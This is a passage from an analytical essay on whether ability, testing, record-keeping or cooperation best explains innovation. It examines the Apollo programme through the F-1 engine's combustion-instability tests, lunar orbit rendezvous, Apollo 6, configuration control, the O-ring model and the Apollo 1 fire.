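Suppose ten scientists each have an independent 20% chance of solving a problem. The chance that at least one of them solves it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. If one of them dies, it falls only to 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 0.87. If ten less able people with a 2% chance each replace the whole group, it falls to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.18. In this example, losing one scientist makes little difference, even though the group's chance of success depends mostly on its members' ability.

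The 2% is an assumption, though, and the lists can't confirm it because they leave out people of similar or lesser ability who tried and failed. They also provide little evidence about discoveries that only one person was in a position to make. Ogburn and Thomas did not deny that ability was necessary, but they doubted that its distribution in the population changes much from one period to another. They therefore looked to accumulated knowledge to explain why some periods are more inventive. This is a sensible argument about changes over time, but it doesn't show what would happen if ability changed.

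### Effects at the margin

The departments Waldinger studied produced less research after losing talented scientists, and so did the co-authors of star scientists who died. These findings show that somewhat less talent led to somewhat less research, but not that talent explains why those departments were so productive to begin with.

The toy case of a society whose output is ability times records times cooperation shows why. With scores of 5, 4 and 3, output is 60, and losing a tenth of its ability reduces output to 54. A second society with the same scores except for an 8 in records has an output of 120, which the same loss reduces to 108. A researcher who measured only this 10% loss would find ability equally important in both societies, although the second produces twice as much entirely because of its better records.

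The falls in output count against one version of the rival accounts, in which output depends only on the scarcest factor and that factor is cooperation or equipment. If that were true, losing a few professors would have made no difference. These universities evidently had no surplus of whatever the professors took with them.

It is harder to infer from these losses how much research would gain from adding scientists. A department that suffers when it loses its best chemist might benefit much less from hiring a second one of the same quality, especially if the two would compete for the same students and instruments. All these scientists also worked within the ordinary range of human ability and had long training in their subjects, so the studies can't show what a much more able newcomer would achieve or how much of that training the newcomer would still need.

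## Apollo's engines and flights: how much was learned by testing

When President Kennedy proposed in May 1961 to land a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, NASA had just 15 minutes of human spaceflight experience, as Haigh (2019) points out in *Hey Google, What's a Moonshot?* Its engineers were much more experienced than that figure suggests, because some had been building large rockets since the 1930s.

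### What Apollo inherited

Wernher von Braun had led development of the V-2, the German wartime missile. After the war he and more than a hundred colleagues went to work for the US Army and built the Redstone missile, a fairly direct descendant of the V-2, and then the larger Jupiter. A Redstone carried Alan Shepard on that first 15-minute flight. According to NASA, von Braun's team began work in 1956, five years before Kennedy's speech, on the studies that eventually led to the Saturn rockets.

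The first of these, the Saturn I, reused a great deal from earlier rockets. Its designers clustered eight tanks of the Redstone's diameter around one of the Jupiter's diameter, and powered the stage with eight H-1 engines, which the engine company Rocketdyne had developed from a missile engine. Bilstein (1980), in *Stages to Saturn*, says that the deadline made existing hardware especially attractive and that the public doesn't generally appreciate this.

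Officials expected half of the ten Saturn I launches to fail, and none did. If each launch had had an even chance, the probability of ten successes in a row would have been 1 in 1,024, so the engineers evidently knew more than they thought. In the foreword to Bilstein's book, William Lucas, who directed NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, writes that going from the Redstone to the Moon rocket in ten years was like the Wrights going from their 1903 Flyer to a Concorde in 1913. The increase in size was remarkable, but the Redstone's builders already had a working guided rocket, whereas the Wrights had to find out how to control an aeroplane at all.

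NASA learned about flying people in space from two smaller programmes, Mercury and Gemini. Mercury put single astronauts into orbit. Gemini's ten crewed flights in 1965 and 1966 practised what a lunar mission would need, including meeting another spacecraft in orbit and working outside. Spacewalks were harder than expected. In June 1966 Eugene Cernan became exhausted and could hardly see through his fogged visor. NASA responded to such problems with underwater rehearsals and better handholds, and five months later Buzz Aldrin completed his tasks without much trouble.

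### Combustion instability in the F-1

The Saturn V Moon rocket needed a much bigger engine than the H-1. Rocketdyne had started work on one, the F-1, for the Air Force in 1955. NASA took over the project with a contract in January 1959, before it had a rocket or a mission for the engine. The F-1 burned kerosene and liquid oxygen, as earlier engines did, and an executive at Rocketdyne's parent company called it "a big dumb engine". It produced about 1.5 million pounds of thrust, eight times as much as the H-1, and consumed nearly three tonnes of propellant a second.

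The propellants entered through the injector, a metal plate about a metre across with thousands of small holes. If the pressure rises briefly on one side of the chamber, the propellants there may evaporate and burn faster, which raises the pressure further. The disturbance travels through the gas as a sound wave. Friction and the gas escaping through the nozzle take energy out of the wave, but it grows if the extra burning keeps coming at the right moment, as a swing goes higher with well-timed pushes. Engineers call this growth combustion instability, and it can destroy an engine in well under a second.

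A small calculation shows why it was so hard to predict. Suppose the burning adds 3% to the height of the wave in each cycle and the losses remove 2%, for a net gain of 1%. At 500 cycles a second, which is about what the F-1's waves did, the wave will grow in one second by a factor of

1.01⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 145.

If the burning adds only 1%, the net loss is 1%, and the wave shrinks to 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%, of its original height. To predict whether an engine would be stable, a theorist had to know the gain very precisely, and nobody could calculate it for a turbulent mixture of droplets and flame. In November 1962 von Braun wrote that the industry had no adequate criteria for designing a stable injector and therefore worked almost entirely by trial. He complained that this was slow and expensive, and that a solution for one engine usually didn't suit another.

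*Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993) reports that combustion became unstable spontaneously in 20 of 44 full-scale injector tests between January 1959 and May 1960. Rocketdyne then based its designs on the injector from the smaller H-1 engine, which had been more stable, but these did not work at the F-1's size either. In the worst early design the review describes, the pressure swings were four times the average pressure in the chamber. Instability destroyed an entire engine on 28 June 1962 and two more by the end of January 1963. Brainerd Holmes, NASA's head of human spaceflight, asked whether to start on a backup, but the engineers persuaded him that it would take effort away from the F-1.

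### Project First

In October 1962 Rocketdyne set up Project First, a special programme run by a committee. According to Rocketdyne's *History* of the programme, the committee began by reconstructing everything the company had done on the F-1, including every injector it had built, and reviewed the instability problems of earlier engines. It listed 18 possible causes, from the stiffness of the nozzle to gas pockets in the pipes. It also consulted outside experts, including one from Aerojet, a rival engine maker. The committee found that the existing acoustic theory of instability did not explain the F-1 results.

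The committee also needed a better test, because a faulty engine could run smoothly several times by chance. If an engine had a 1% chance of becoming unstable on any firing, 100 firings would have a 37% chance of missing the fault (0.99¹⁰⁰), yet a rocket with five such engines would have about a 5% chance of trouble on every launch. So the engineers set off a small bomb inside the chamber once the engine had reached full thrust. The standard charge was 13.5 grains of powder, less than a gram, and it briefly changed the pressure by about as much as the average pressure itself. The engineers then measured how long the engine took to become stable again, so they could compare each firing with the last instead of recording only a pass or fail.

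The most important changes were to the baffles and the fuel holes. Baffles are metal ribs that project from the injector and divide its surface into compartments, making it harder for a wave to spin round the chamber. According to Oefelein and Yang, no injector without baffles ever recovered from a bomb. The table gives their figures for three successive injectors with baffles. Specific impulse measures how much thrust an engine gets from its propellant, and higher is better.

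| Injector | Diameter of fuel holes | Speed of fuel | Average recovery after a bomb | Specific impulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting design, October 1962 | 4.04 mm | 46.2 m/s | None | 252.4 s |
| Preliminary flight rating, June 1963 | 5.79 mm | 23.2 m/s | 108 milliseconds | 256.5 s |
| Flight rating, January 1965 | 7.14 mm | 17.1 m/s | 46 milliseconds | 264.5 s |

The holes were not responsible for all of the improvement, because the engineers made other changes too. Tilting the oxygen jets away from the baffles, for example, cut the typical recovery time in one set of tests from about 60 milliseconds to less than 13. The engineers also had to reject some changes that damped the waves. A sloping ring round the edge of the injector did so within 20 milliseconds, but it reduced the specific impulse to 239 seconds.

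Theory did help. Experiments with a small rocket motor at Princeton had suggested that an engine is most sensitive when the propellants burn close to the injector. Larger holes slow the fuel down and produce bigger drops, which take longer to evaporate and so burn further away. This gave the engineers a reason to enlarge the holes, but they needed full-scale firings to find out by how much. At first they could not tell whether the benefit came from the wider jets or from the slower fuel, but they adopted the larger holes anyway, much as Boyd and colleagues' forager copies his uncle's bow without knowing exactly why it works.

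Oefelein and Yang count about 3,200 full-scale tests in the development of the F-1. Some 2,000 of them were in Project First, which averaged about ten tests a week for four years and ended in September 1966. *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution* describes the effort as 2,000 tests of 210 different injector designs, but 210 is the number of possible pairings of the 14 injector configurations and 15 baffle designs it counts. The list of tests in Oefelein and Yang's review has only about 30 combinations, and they say that over 90% of the firings went to one family of hole patterns with a single baffle layout. The engineers picked a promising design early and spent most of their time refining its details, rather than testing every combination and keeping the best.

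NASA says that 65 F-1 engines flew on 13 Saturn Vs without combustion instability. Yet a senior Rocketdyne engineer admitted in 1967 that nobody completely understood its causes, and in 1993 Oefelein and Yang still thought that the records of full-scale tests were the best guide to designing such engines. This matches the record-and-test account's prediction, in the first section's table, of how makers will answer when asked why a design works.

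It is harder to say how much ability contributed. Rocketdyne's engineers were presumably about as clever in 1962, when their engines were blowing up, as they were in 1965. But Project First also brought in specialists such as Luigi Crocco of Princeton, and NASA sent engineers to Rome to consult him while he was on sabbatical. So talent, testing and money increased together. Bilstein found that he often couldn't credit an achievement to one person, because most important decisions came out of elaborate team efforts. One Marshall veteran told Bilstein he would prefer a history of Saturn that mentioned no people.

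### The route to the Moon

Apollo's engineers settled some of their biggest questions without testing. In 1961 they had not agreed how to get to the Moon. They could send one enormous spacecraft to land there and fly straight back, or assemble a spacecraft in Earth orbit from several launches. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center, campaigned for a third method, lunar orbit rendezvous. The main spacecraft would stay in orbit round the Moon while a small lander went to the surface and came back to meet it.

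The advantage comes from the rocket equation. To change its speed by Δ*v* with an exhaust speed of *u*, a rocket must start with

e^(Δ*v*/*u*)

times the mass that it finishes with. Landing from lunar orbit and climbing back takes about 4 km/s altogether, and the exhaust of a suitable engine leaves at about 3 km/s. The ratio is therefore e^(4/3), or about 3.8, so every tonne that goes down and comes back requires at least 2.8 tonnes of propellant. The capsule in which the astronauts returned to Earth weighed nearly six tonnes, mostly because it had to survive re-entry. Leaving it in lunar orbit saved about 16 tonnes of propellant, and more once one counts the tanks and the fuel for the journey home. With savings of this size, a single Saturn V could do the job.

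Others had thought of this before Houbolt, and many colleagues initially disliked it because a failed rendezvous near the Moon would leave the crew with no way home. In November 1961 he bypassed several managers and wrote to Robert Seamans, NASA's associate administrator. Von Braun changed his mind and backed the idea in June 1962, and NASA announced the decision in July. Two crewed spacecraft did not meet in orbit until December 1965, during the Gemini programme.

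Houbolt's calculation is good evidence for the ability account, or at least for the value of reasoning. Engine tests could not have shown that the spacecraft should come in two parts, and building all three systems to compare them would have been far too expensive. But the calculation worked because it used a very accurate equation that physicists had known for decades. Engineers had no equally reliable equation for the burning inside an F-1, so Houbolt's success doesn't imply that a clever enough engineer could have skipped the 2,000 firings.

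His analysis also didn't settle whether astronauts could reliably find another spacecraft in practice. If Gemini had shown that they couldn't, NASA would have had to redesign the mission with only a few years to go.

### All-up testing

Von Braun's team was used to testing rockets in steps. The first four Saturn I rockets flew with dummy upper stages, and the team planned to introduce the Saturn V in much the same way. In late 1963 George Mueller, who had replaced Holmes and had worked on Air Force missiles, told the team to fly all three stages live from the first launch. This became known as all-up testing.

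Suppose each stage has a 90% chance of working. A first launch with dummy upper stages tests only the first stage. If all the stages are live, there is a 90% chance that the launch will also test the second stage and an 81% chance that it will test the third. The disadvantage is a 10% chance of destroying two good upper stages because the first one failed. This was a sensible risk for a programme with plenty of money and a deadline.

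A single Saturn V launch could provide separate information about each part of the rocket, because the stages had already fired on the ground and carried instruments that radioed measurements back during flight. Someone watching the Wrights' glider hit a sand dune in 1901 did not get such detailed information. Testing the whole rocket in one flight therefore conflicts less than it seems to with the Wrights' practice of testing one function at a time.

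The first Saturn V performed very well on Apollo 4, on 9 November 1967, but the second had problems on Apollo 6. The third carried Apollo 8's crew round the Moon in December 1968. NASA had made only two test launches of the Saturn V before then, which is hard to reconcile with the view that Apollo succeeded because NASA kept launching rockets until they stopped failing.

### Apollo and Silicon Valley

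Haigh goes further and calls Silicon Valley's way of innovating the exact opposite of Apollo's. He was responding to Astro Teller, the head of Google's "moonshot factory", who had recommended making mistakes quickly and cheaply. Teller's laboratory had abandoned a cargo airship because the first one would have cost $200 million. Haigh argues that NASA committed to a fixed goal and date without building prototypes first, then spent whatever it took. Since nobody can schedule a scientific breakthrough, the engineers had to push existing technology further, and when two methods would work they chose the better-proven and more expensive one.

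Haigh is right that NASA could not change its goal partway through, but a fixed goal still allows a great deal of iteration on the parts. He himself mentions the sequence of Apollo flights, the Gemini trials and the systematic ground tests. Project First was more or less a build-and-fail programme, though a very expensive one with a fixed objective. NASA was not always as cautious as Haigh suggests. Lunar orbit rendezvous was the less proven option, and the Saturn's upper stages burned liquid hydrogen, which Bilstein cites as an outstanding example of technological advance.

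NASA also didn't celebrate failure. In January 1967 a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule killed three astronauts during a ground test, and crewed flights stopped for 20 months. Haigh lists the pure oxygen in the cabin, poor wiring and a bad escape system among the causes. Mercury and Gemini had also used pure oxygen on the launch pad, without a fire. When a danger is rare, keeping what has worked is a poor rule unless someone has deliberately provoked the danger, as the engine team did with its bombs.

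### Apollo 6

The second Saturn V took off on 4 April 1968. After about two minutes it began to shake lengthwise, with a force of up to 0.6 g, more than twice what its designers had allowed for. A panel came off the section that housed the lunar module. Then one of the five engines in the second stage lost power and shut down, followed two seconds later by another. The guidance computer compensated by running the remaining three for 58 seconds longer than planned, and the rocket reached a lopsided orbit. There the third stage failed to restart, which it would have to do on the way to the Moon.

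Flight data narrowed down the causes. The first engine to stop had started losing performance more than three minutes earlier, while the second had been running normally. Somebody had crossed the two engines' wires, so the computer's command to shut down the faulty engine also turned off the healthy one.

The fault in the bad engine was in a thin pipe that carried liquid hydrogen to its igniter. Part of the pipe was a flexible metal bellows. The engine had passed its ground tests because the cold pipe condensed the surrounding air, and the resulting layer of liquid air damped the vibration of the bellows. Space has no air to condense, and when engineers repeated the test in a vacuum, the bellows failed. A similar break had probably stopped the third stage from restarting.

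| Fault | Cause | Change before Apollo 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Lengthwise shaking | Variations in thrust matched the natural frequencies of the propellant pipes and the rocket's structure | Helium in the valves, to act as a cushion |
| Second-stage engine failure, and probably the failed restart | Bellows in the igniter pipe broke in a vacuum | Stronger pipes with rigid bends |
| Lost panel | Air and water trapped in its honeycomb structure expanded | Small holes to let the gas out, and a layer of cork against moisture |

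About 1,000 engineers worked on the rocket's shaking alone. They had already known about this kind of vibration and thought they had designed the rocket to avoid it.

Apollo 6 shows the limits of testing on the ground. Another hundred firings in air would not have revealed the problem, because every one of them would have had the same protective layer. A flight exposed it, and explaining it took careful investigation. The number of tests matters less than whether they reproduce the conditions that cause trouble, and somebody has to work out what those conditions are.

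NASA then put people on the next Saturn V. A manager who relied only on the record of past flights, one good and one bad, would surely have asked for a third uncrewed test. Marshall's engineers judged it unnecessary because they had tested the repairs and thought they understood each fault. They relied on a causal explanation of the faults, which was apparently correct.

Saturn's launch record also depends on whether Apollo 6 counts as a failure. Lucas writes in his foreword that none of the 32 Saturn launches failed, but Mueller said at one point that Apollo 6 would "have to be defined as a failure".

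### NASA's own explanation

NASA's *What Made Apollo A Success?* (SP-287, 1971) collects articles by managers at the Houston centre responsible for the spacecraft. In the introduction, Low, who managed the spacecraft programme, emphasises design principles, "all-important" testing, strict control of changes and the investigation of every anomaly. In a later chapter, *Action on Mission Evaluation and Flight Anomalies*, Arabian says that the aim after each flight was to get as much information from it as possible.

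*NASA SP-287* (2023), a set of notes on the collection, summarises Low's rules for design. Low wanted engineers to build a system simply and then duplicate many of its components, so that a second could take over if the first failed. If a part fails once in 100 flights and its duplicate fails independently, both will fail on only one flight in 10,000. The crossed wires on Apollo 6 showed that failures are not always independent. Low also wanted so few connections between complicated pieces of equipment that one person could fully understand each connection and deal with a change on either side. This resembles Bradshaw's explanation of the Wrights, who could work on lift and control separately. It also qualifies the cooperative production account, since a good design can reduce how much coordination thousands of specialists need.

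Many of Apollo's tests checked workmanship and taught the designers nothing new. When turbine blades failed during a 1966 test of the first stage of a smaller Saturn rocket, investigators found that the supplier had cast them from the wrong steel. The usual X-ray inspection only compared blades within a batch, so it missed a batch in which every blade was made of the wrong steel. The investigators eventually found ten engines with the wrong blades. A project with thousands of suppliers needs this kind of testing even if its designs are perfect.

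SP-287 is useful, but its contributors were explaining their own success and naturally credited what they had been in charge of. It leaves out the rockets. It also doesn't compare Apollo with a failed programme, which might have had equally sensible principles. The Soviet Moon rocket allows that comparison, particularly because its builders never fired the complete first stage on the ground.

### Firing an old engine in 2013

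Bilstein wrote such a technical book for posterity, because many of the Saturn manuals had already disappeared or been scattered by 1980. Oefelein and Yang also said that one of their aims was to preserve the experience gained with the F-1, and they collected the surviving test results in one database.

In 2013 engineers at Marshall, many of them too young to remember Apollo, studied the F-1 as a possible basis for a new booster. They took a stored engine apart, scanned the pieces to make computer models, and refurbished and fired its gas generator, the small burner that drives the pumps. NASA still had the Saturn drawings, despite a popular story that it had lost or destroyed them, but the drawings left out much of what the workers had done to make the parts fit and function. Welders and machinists had finished and adjusted each engine by hand, often without writing down how, and by 2013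 many of them had died or long since retired.

Some of this tacit knowledge took a long time to acquire. One of the alloys in the F-1's turbine assembly tended to crack next to the weld, and Rocketdyne spent considerable time finding the right conditions and training its welders. Nobody could learn to make that weld from a drawing that shows only where it goes. The test reports record which other injector hole sizes the engineers tried and why they gave them up, which a drawing of the final injector doesn't show. For somebody designing a different engine, the reports may well be more valuable than the plans.

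This loss was less serious than the loss of kayaks among the Polar Inuit. The engineers of 2013 could read the old reports, measure the old parts and run one of them successfully. They did not build a new F-1, so nobody knows how many failures they would have had before it worked. They might not have wanted the old skills back, because the companies that proposed an updated F-1 planned to simplify it for modern manufacturing, with fewer parts and much less hand welding.

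## Apollo's organisation: coordinating 400,000 people

Tests showed NASA's engineers how each engine and stage behaved, but parts made by different companies also had to work together. Fox Business' *The Apollo 11 Moon landing cost billions of dollars* (2019) gives the familiar figure of 400,000 people for the effort to put two men on the Moon. That is close to Wellerstein's estimate of everyone the Manhattan Project hired.

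According to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, the United States spent $25.8 billion on Apollo between 1960 and 1973 (about $309 billion in 2025 dollars), including $9.4 billion on rockets and $8.1 billion on spacecraft. Apollo and its supporting programmes made up about 60% of NASA's spending in those years. Spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. The society thinks this early funding helped ensure success, because hard problems stay unsolved without it. But funding alone did not keep the work coordinated, and one of NASA's largest contractors fell more than a year behind schedule.

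### Missiles that no longer matched their drawings

In *The Secret of Apollo*, the historian Stephen Johnson attributes the programme's success to systems management, the procedures that keep thousands of separately made parts compatible, on schedule and traceable. His companion history, *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation* (2002), traces these procedures to the American ballistic missile programmes of the 1950s.

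Aircraft makers had usually worked one step at a time. A company built a prototype, the Air Force flew it, and engineers added guns and radios later. To save time, General Bernard Schriever, who ran the missile programme, had engineers design the missiles, factory tooling and launch bases all at once. A change to one component could then mean scrapping tools, rebuilding a base and retraining its crew. Testing was also harder, because every flight destroyed the missile and there was no pilot to report what had gone wrong.

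The first series of Atlas missiles had three successes and five failures. A later version, the Atlas D, succeeded 68% of the time. Of its 13 failures, Johnson attributes five to random faults in parts, four to mistakes by personnel, two to engine problems and two to flaws in the design. Cleverer designers might have prevented the engine problems and design flaws, but these caused only four of the 13 failures.

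Engineers also found that some missiles had failed because people rushing to fix problems had modified them without recording the changes, so the hardware on the launch pad no longer matched the design. The Air Force and its contractors responded with configuration control, which required every design change to be reviewed, approved and recorded before it was made. They took much of it from Boeing, which already had a board that made sure every affected department looked at a proposed change.

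### What happened to a proposed change

Johnson gives the example of an engineer who wants to raise the voltage of a power supply from 5 volts to 7. Every component that draws power from it has to change as well. Under configuration control, the engineer could not simply make the change and tell a few colleagues. The procedure went roughly as follows:

1. The engineer submitted a written request, with an estimate of what the change would cost and how long it would delay the work. Without the estimate, managers rejected the request.
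2. A board with members from every organisation involved considered it. The people responsible for the radio, for example, could object that 7 volts would burn it out.
3. If the board approved, the government committed itself to paying. If it refused, a contractor who went ahead anyway bore the cost.
4. Engineers then updated the specifications, drawings, hardware and test procedures, so that they all matched again.

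The estimates let managers predict a project's costs and hold engineers to their own figures. Samuel Phillips, the Air Force officer who ran the Minuteman missile programme, saw the value of this early and promoted it. Minuteman came in on schedule and at its expected cost. But it burned solid fuel, which avoided the leaks and pump trouble of earlier missiles, so its success can't be credited to the procedures alone. The liquid-fuelled Atlas, Titan and Thor-Delta are better evidence. All three became more than 90% reliable as satellite launchers from the mid-1960s, though engineers had also had years to correct their designs.

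George Mueller, who introduced all-up testing at NASA, recruited Phillips to direct Apollo. According to NASA (2013), Phillips brought configuration control and a scheduling method called the Program Evaluation and Review Technique. He expected NASA's engineers to resist. DVIDS, an American military news service, reports that in January 1964 he asked Schriever for more Air Force officers, then listed 55 posts for them, mostly in project control and configuration management. Lichtgarn writes in *The Secret of Apollo*, a review of Johnson's book, that Mueller and Phillips "knocked heads together" with the new system.

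### The O-ring model

A missile fails if any essential part of it fails. Schriever's engineers calculated that a missile needed to succeed in 90% of ideal tests to have an even chance of working in a war, so each subsystem could fail only 2 or 3% of the time. If four subsystems each work 97.5% of the time, all four will work in about 90% of flights (0.975⁴ ≈ 0.90).

The economist Michael Kremer later used the same kind of multiplication in a general model of production. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure led to the destruction of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In a simplified form, a product requires *n* tasks, *q*₁ is the quality of the work on the first task, and so on, and expected output is proportional to

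*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ.

If quality means the chance of getting a task right, the product is the chance of getting everything right. The table shows how this chance depends on the number of tasks.

| Critical tasks | Workers get each one right 99.9% of the time | Workers get each one right 99.99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 37% |

If extra care raises each task's chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%, it hardly matters in a project of ten tasks. But when a thousand tasks must all succeed, it raises the project's chance of success from about 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) to about 90% (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). This may be one reason the Wrights could manage with brief and incomplete notes and Apollo's contractors could not.

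Kremer's model treats quality as the workers' skill. It can therefore support the ability account, because a small improvement in everybody's skill more than doubles the success rate. But an inspector who catches nine out of ten mistakes also reduces an error rate of 0.1% to 0.01%, without making the workers more skilled. The model shows that errors matter more as a project grows, whatever the best way of removing them.

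It also makes the value of good workers depend on their colleagues. Suppose one worker gets a critical task right only half the time, and a replacement never fails. The replacement raises the project's chance of success from 45% to 90% if the rest of the work succeeds 90% of the time, but only from 5% to 10% if the rest succeeds 10% of the time.

The model is too pessimistic about Apollo in one respect, because Low's engineers duplicated many components, so a single fault often did no harm. But it also leaves out an important kind of failure, in which every team meets its specification but the machine doesn't work because two specifications conflict. A thousand parts make 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs. The parts in most pairs don't affect each other, but somebody has to know which pairs are the exceptions.

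### North American Aviation in 1965

Having a procedure did not guarantee that people followed it. North American Aviation was building the command module, which would carry the astronauts, and the second stage of the Saturn V. Both were late and over budget, so in November 1965 Phillips took a team to find out why.

According to the team's notes in NASA's *Phillips Report* (1965), the company had rescheduled one important test article for the second stage five times, delaying it by more than a year in total, and its cost estimate for the ten-stage programme had more than tripled. Each organisation in the responsible division "defines its own job, its own schedules, and its own budget". The programme managers did not control the connections between these organisations, and they directly controlled less than half of the labour on their own programmes. The company's engineers were also not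 following the configuration procedures it had agreed with NASA.

Phillips's team firmly believed that the division had too many people and could do the job better with fewer. Their view counts against a crude version of the cooperative production account, in which adding specialists always helps. Extra people without defined roles create more work to coordinate.

In a letter held by NASA, Mueller told the company's president that he found it hard to understand how a firm with its "background and demonstrated competence" had spent four and a half years and over half a billion dollars on the second stage without firing one with its flight systems operating. The firm certainly had able engineers in at least one other division, since Rocketdyne was solving the F-1's combustion problems in the same years.

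The evidence only partly supports reading this as a case of good people and bad control. NASA's team also complained of poor workmanship, and Mueller told the company's president to improve the division's technical competence as well as its management. He suggested moving out senior people who were not really contributing. NASA later said that the company had largely corrected the problems during 1966. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better control, better people or simply another year of work.

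### The Apollo 1 fire

The command module that burned in January 1967 was on North American's production line during the Phillips review. According to NASA's *Report of the Apollo 204 Review Board*, the company delivered it with 113 significant engineering orders still to carry out and issued another 623 afterwards. At the time of the fire, 22 recent orders were missing from the configuration records. Workers had also placed items in the cabin that the inspection records did not list, according to a chronology reproduced by Apollo Explorer.

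This was clearly weak control, but it is less clear that it caused the fire. The investigators never identified the exact source of ignition, though they thought an electrical arc near the floor was most likely. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) criticises the handling of change orders and configuration control, but puts more weight on complacency. Nobody had classified the test as hazardous, so the launch pad had no proper rescue equipment and no doctor nearby. NASA's officials had reasoned that a fire needs oxygen, fuel and a source of ignition, and believed they had eliminated every source of ignition.

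Earlier tests had encouraged this view. The same capsule had spent six and a quarter hours full of pure oxygen above normal atmospheric pressure, about two and a half times as long as in the fatal test, without catching fire. NASA also had a written warning from research it had commissioned on fires in oxygen-rich air, but hundreds of highly trained people, including the astronauts, failed to connect it with what they were doing.

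Better configuration records would not have corrected this mistake, because someone who thinks a fire is impossible has no reason to act on even an accurate list of combustible material. Stricter control of what went into the cabin might still have reduced the damage. After the accident NASA severely restricted flammable materials, and the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences considered this the most important improvement.

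NASA's witnesses testified that the problems Phillips had found were unrelated to the fire, and the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center also says that his report had little direct bearing on it. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy were less satisfied, pointing out that the review board's conclusions partly resembled Phillips's and that nobody knew exactly how the fire had started. They did not claim that the problems had caused the fire, which seems appropriately cautious.

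### The lunar module's throttle

A smaller error is easier to trace. The lunar module's engine took a moment to respond when the computer changed the throttle, and the programmers needed to know how long. They took the figure from an interface control document, in which two organisations record what each needs to know about the other's equipment. The document gave the delay as 0.3 seconds. The engine's makers had since improved its performance, cutting the delay to about 0.075 seconds, but nobody had updated the document.

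*Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* (Eyles, 2004) is a first-hand account by the programmer who wrote the throttle routine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The computer calculated the engine's thrust from the spacecraft's change in speed since the last reading. If the computer had just increased the thrust, this measurement captured only part of the increase, so the program had to add the missing part. Adding too much would make the program overestimate the thrust and order too little. It would then overcorrect in the other direction, and the thrust would swing up and down.

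Eyles tested his routine on a simulator that used the documented delay of 0.3 seconds. Compensating for 0.1 seconds reduced the swings and compensating for 0.2 seconds seemed to remove them, so he stopped there. His colleague Allan Klumpp knew 0.3 was the correct figure but let the decision stand because he thought it important to encourage self-reliance. Apollo 11 and 12 both flew with compensation for 0.2 seconds.

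This was still far too much, and the throttle was barely stable. After Apollo 12, Clint Tillman of Grumman, which built the lunar module, found in the flight data that the thrust had swung by about 25% from peak to trough near the end of both landings. Klumpp then traced the cause. His analysis also indicated that with the "correct" 0.3 seconds, the engine would have oscillated between its lowest and highest thrust. Eyles concludes that Apollo 11 would then have had to abandon its landing, and he invites somebody with no personal stake to check this.

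If he is right, a programmer saved the landing by not following the document. But the programmer did not know that the document was wrong, and his simulator contained the same error. He had chosen a lower figure because it seemed sufficient and he disliked cluttering his program. This was lucky, because another programmer might just as easily have rounded up.

### The price of the procedures

Johnson acknowledges that configuration control was expensive and that critics often call systems management too bureaucratic, but he argues that almost any development project needs some way to coordinate changes. Schriever made fast progress at first by avoiding the Air Force's bureaucracy, but he also lost some useful checks by doing so.

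A rough calculation supports Johnson in Apollo's case. The Planetary Society's figure of $6.6 billion for the Saturn V, which includes development, comes to $440 million for each of the 15 rockets NASA planned. Replacing a lost rocket would have cost less, since NASA would not have had to pay for the development again. If a replacement cost a quarter as much, a $10,000 review would pay for itself if it had better than a 1 in 11,000 chance of saving a rocket. The same review would be much harder to justify for a phone app whose maker can reverse a bad change within an hour.

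The review procedures probably did more harm by causing delays than by taking up reviewers' time, and they also blocked some good ideas. Late in the programme, Eyles and his colleagues wrote landing software that tolerated a heavily overloaded computer, and a version that let astronauts choose their landing spot more precisely. Both worked in simulations, but with few missions left, the board in charge of the software refused to make major changes, and neither version flew.

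Skilled people also found ways round normal procedures. Houbolt had bypassed his managers to argue for lunar orbit rendezvous. On Apollo 14, a faulty switch kept sending the computer a signal to abandon the landing, and Eyles devised a workaround that the astronauts entered in 61 keystrokes. Those who credit Apollo's success to ability can fairly argue that no committee would have thought of it in time.

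But the workaround depended on good records. Eyles had written the code that read the switch, and the programmers had a complete printed listing of the onboard software, so they could work out which numbers to change. If engineers had changed that software without recording it, as they had with the early missiles, the same 61 keystrokes could have been dangerous.

NASA also tried to allow for emergencies. When Phillips's team reviewed North American, it asked the company for a quicker route for urgent problems, with the normal requirements to be completed afterwards. Later in the programme, the contractor's own board could approve minor changes. During final checks or launch preparation, a NASA panel at the factory could approve a change needed to make a single module work, as long as it told a higher panel within 24 hours. Rules like these let experts act quickly while keeping everyone else's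 drawings accurate.

### Cooperation or record-keeping

Configuration control is a form of both cooperation and record-keeping, so Apollo's use of it doesn't immediately favour either account. The failures are more informative, and Eyles describes two others. In January 1968, on the first uncrewed flight of the lunar module, engineers worried about a leaking fuel valve and changed the starting procedure shortly before launch. The engine started slowly, and the computer shut it down as faulty. The programmers could easily have set the computer to wait longer, but nobody had told them about the change.

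The other concerned the alarms during Apollo 11's landing. An interface document required two electrical signals to have the same frequency but not to be in step. Because of this mismatch, a radar sent the computer a flood of meaningless pulses, which used up about 13% of its time when it had only about 10% to spare. The computer kept working because Hal Laning of MIT had designed it to run the most important jobs first, and because it could restart and drop the less important ones. Testers had seen and documented the mismatch on an earlier lunar module, but nobody had corrected it.

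| Failure | State of the record | What went wrong between people |
|---|---|---|
| Early missiles | Changes on the launch pad missing | Designers and launch crews were working on different versions |
| First lunar module flight | Programmers had the old starting procedure | Nobody told them about the late change |
| Radar signals on Apollo 11 | Testers had documented the fault | Nobody corrected it |
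| Throttle delay | Out of date | Nobody told the programmers that the engine had improved |
| Apollo 1 | Research on oxygen fires available, capsule's own records incomplete | Nobody applied the research to the test |

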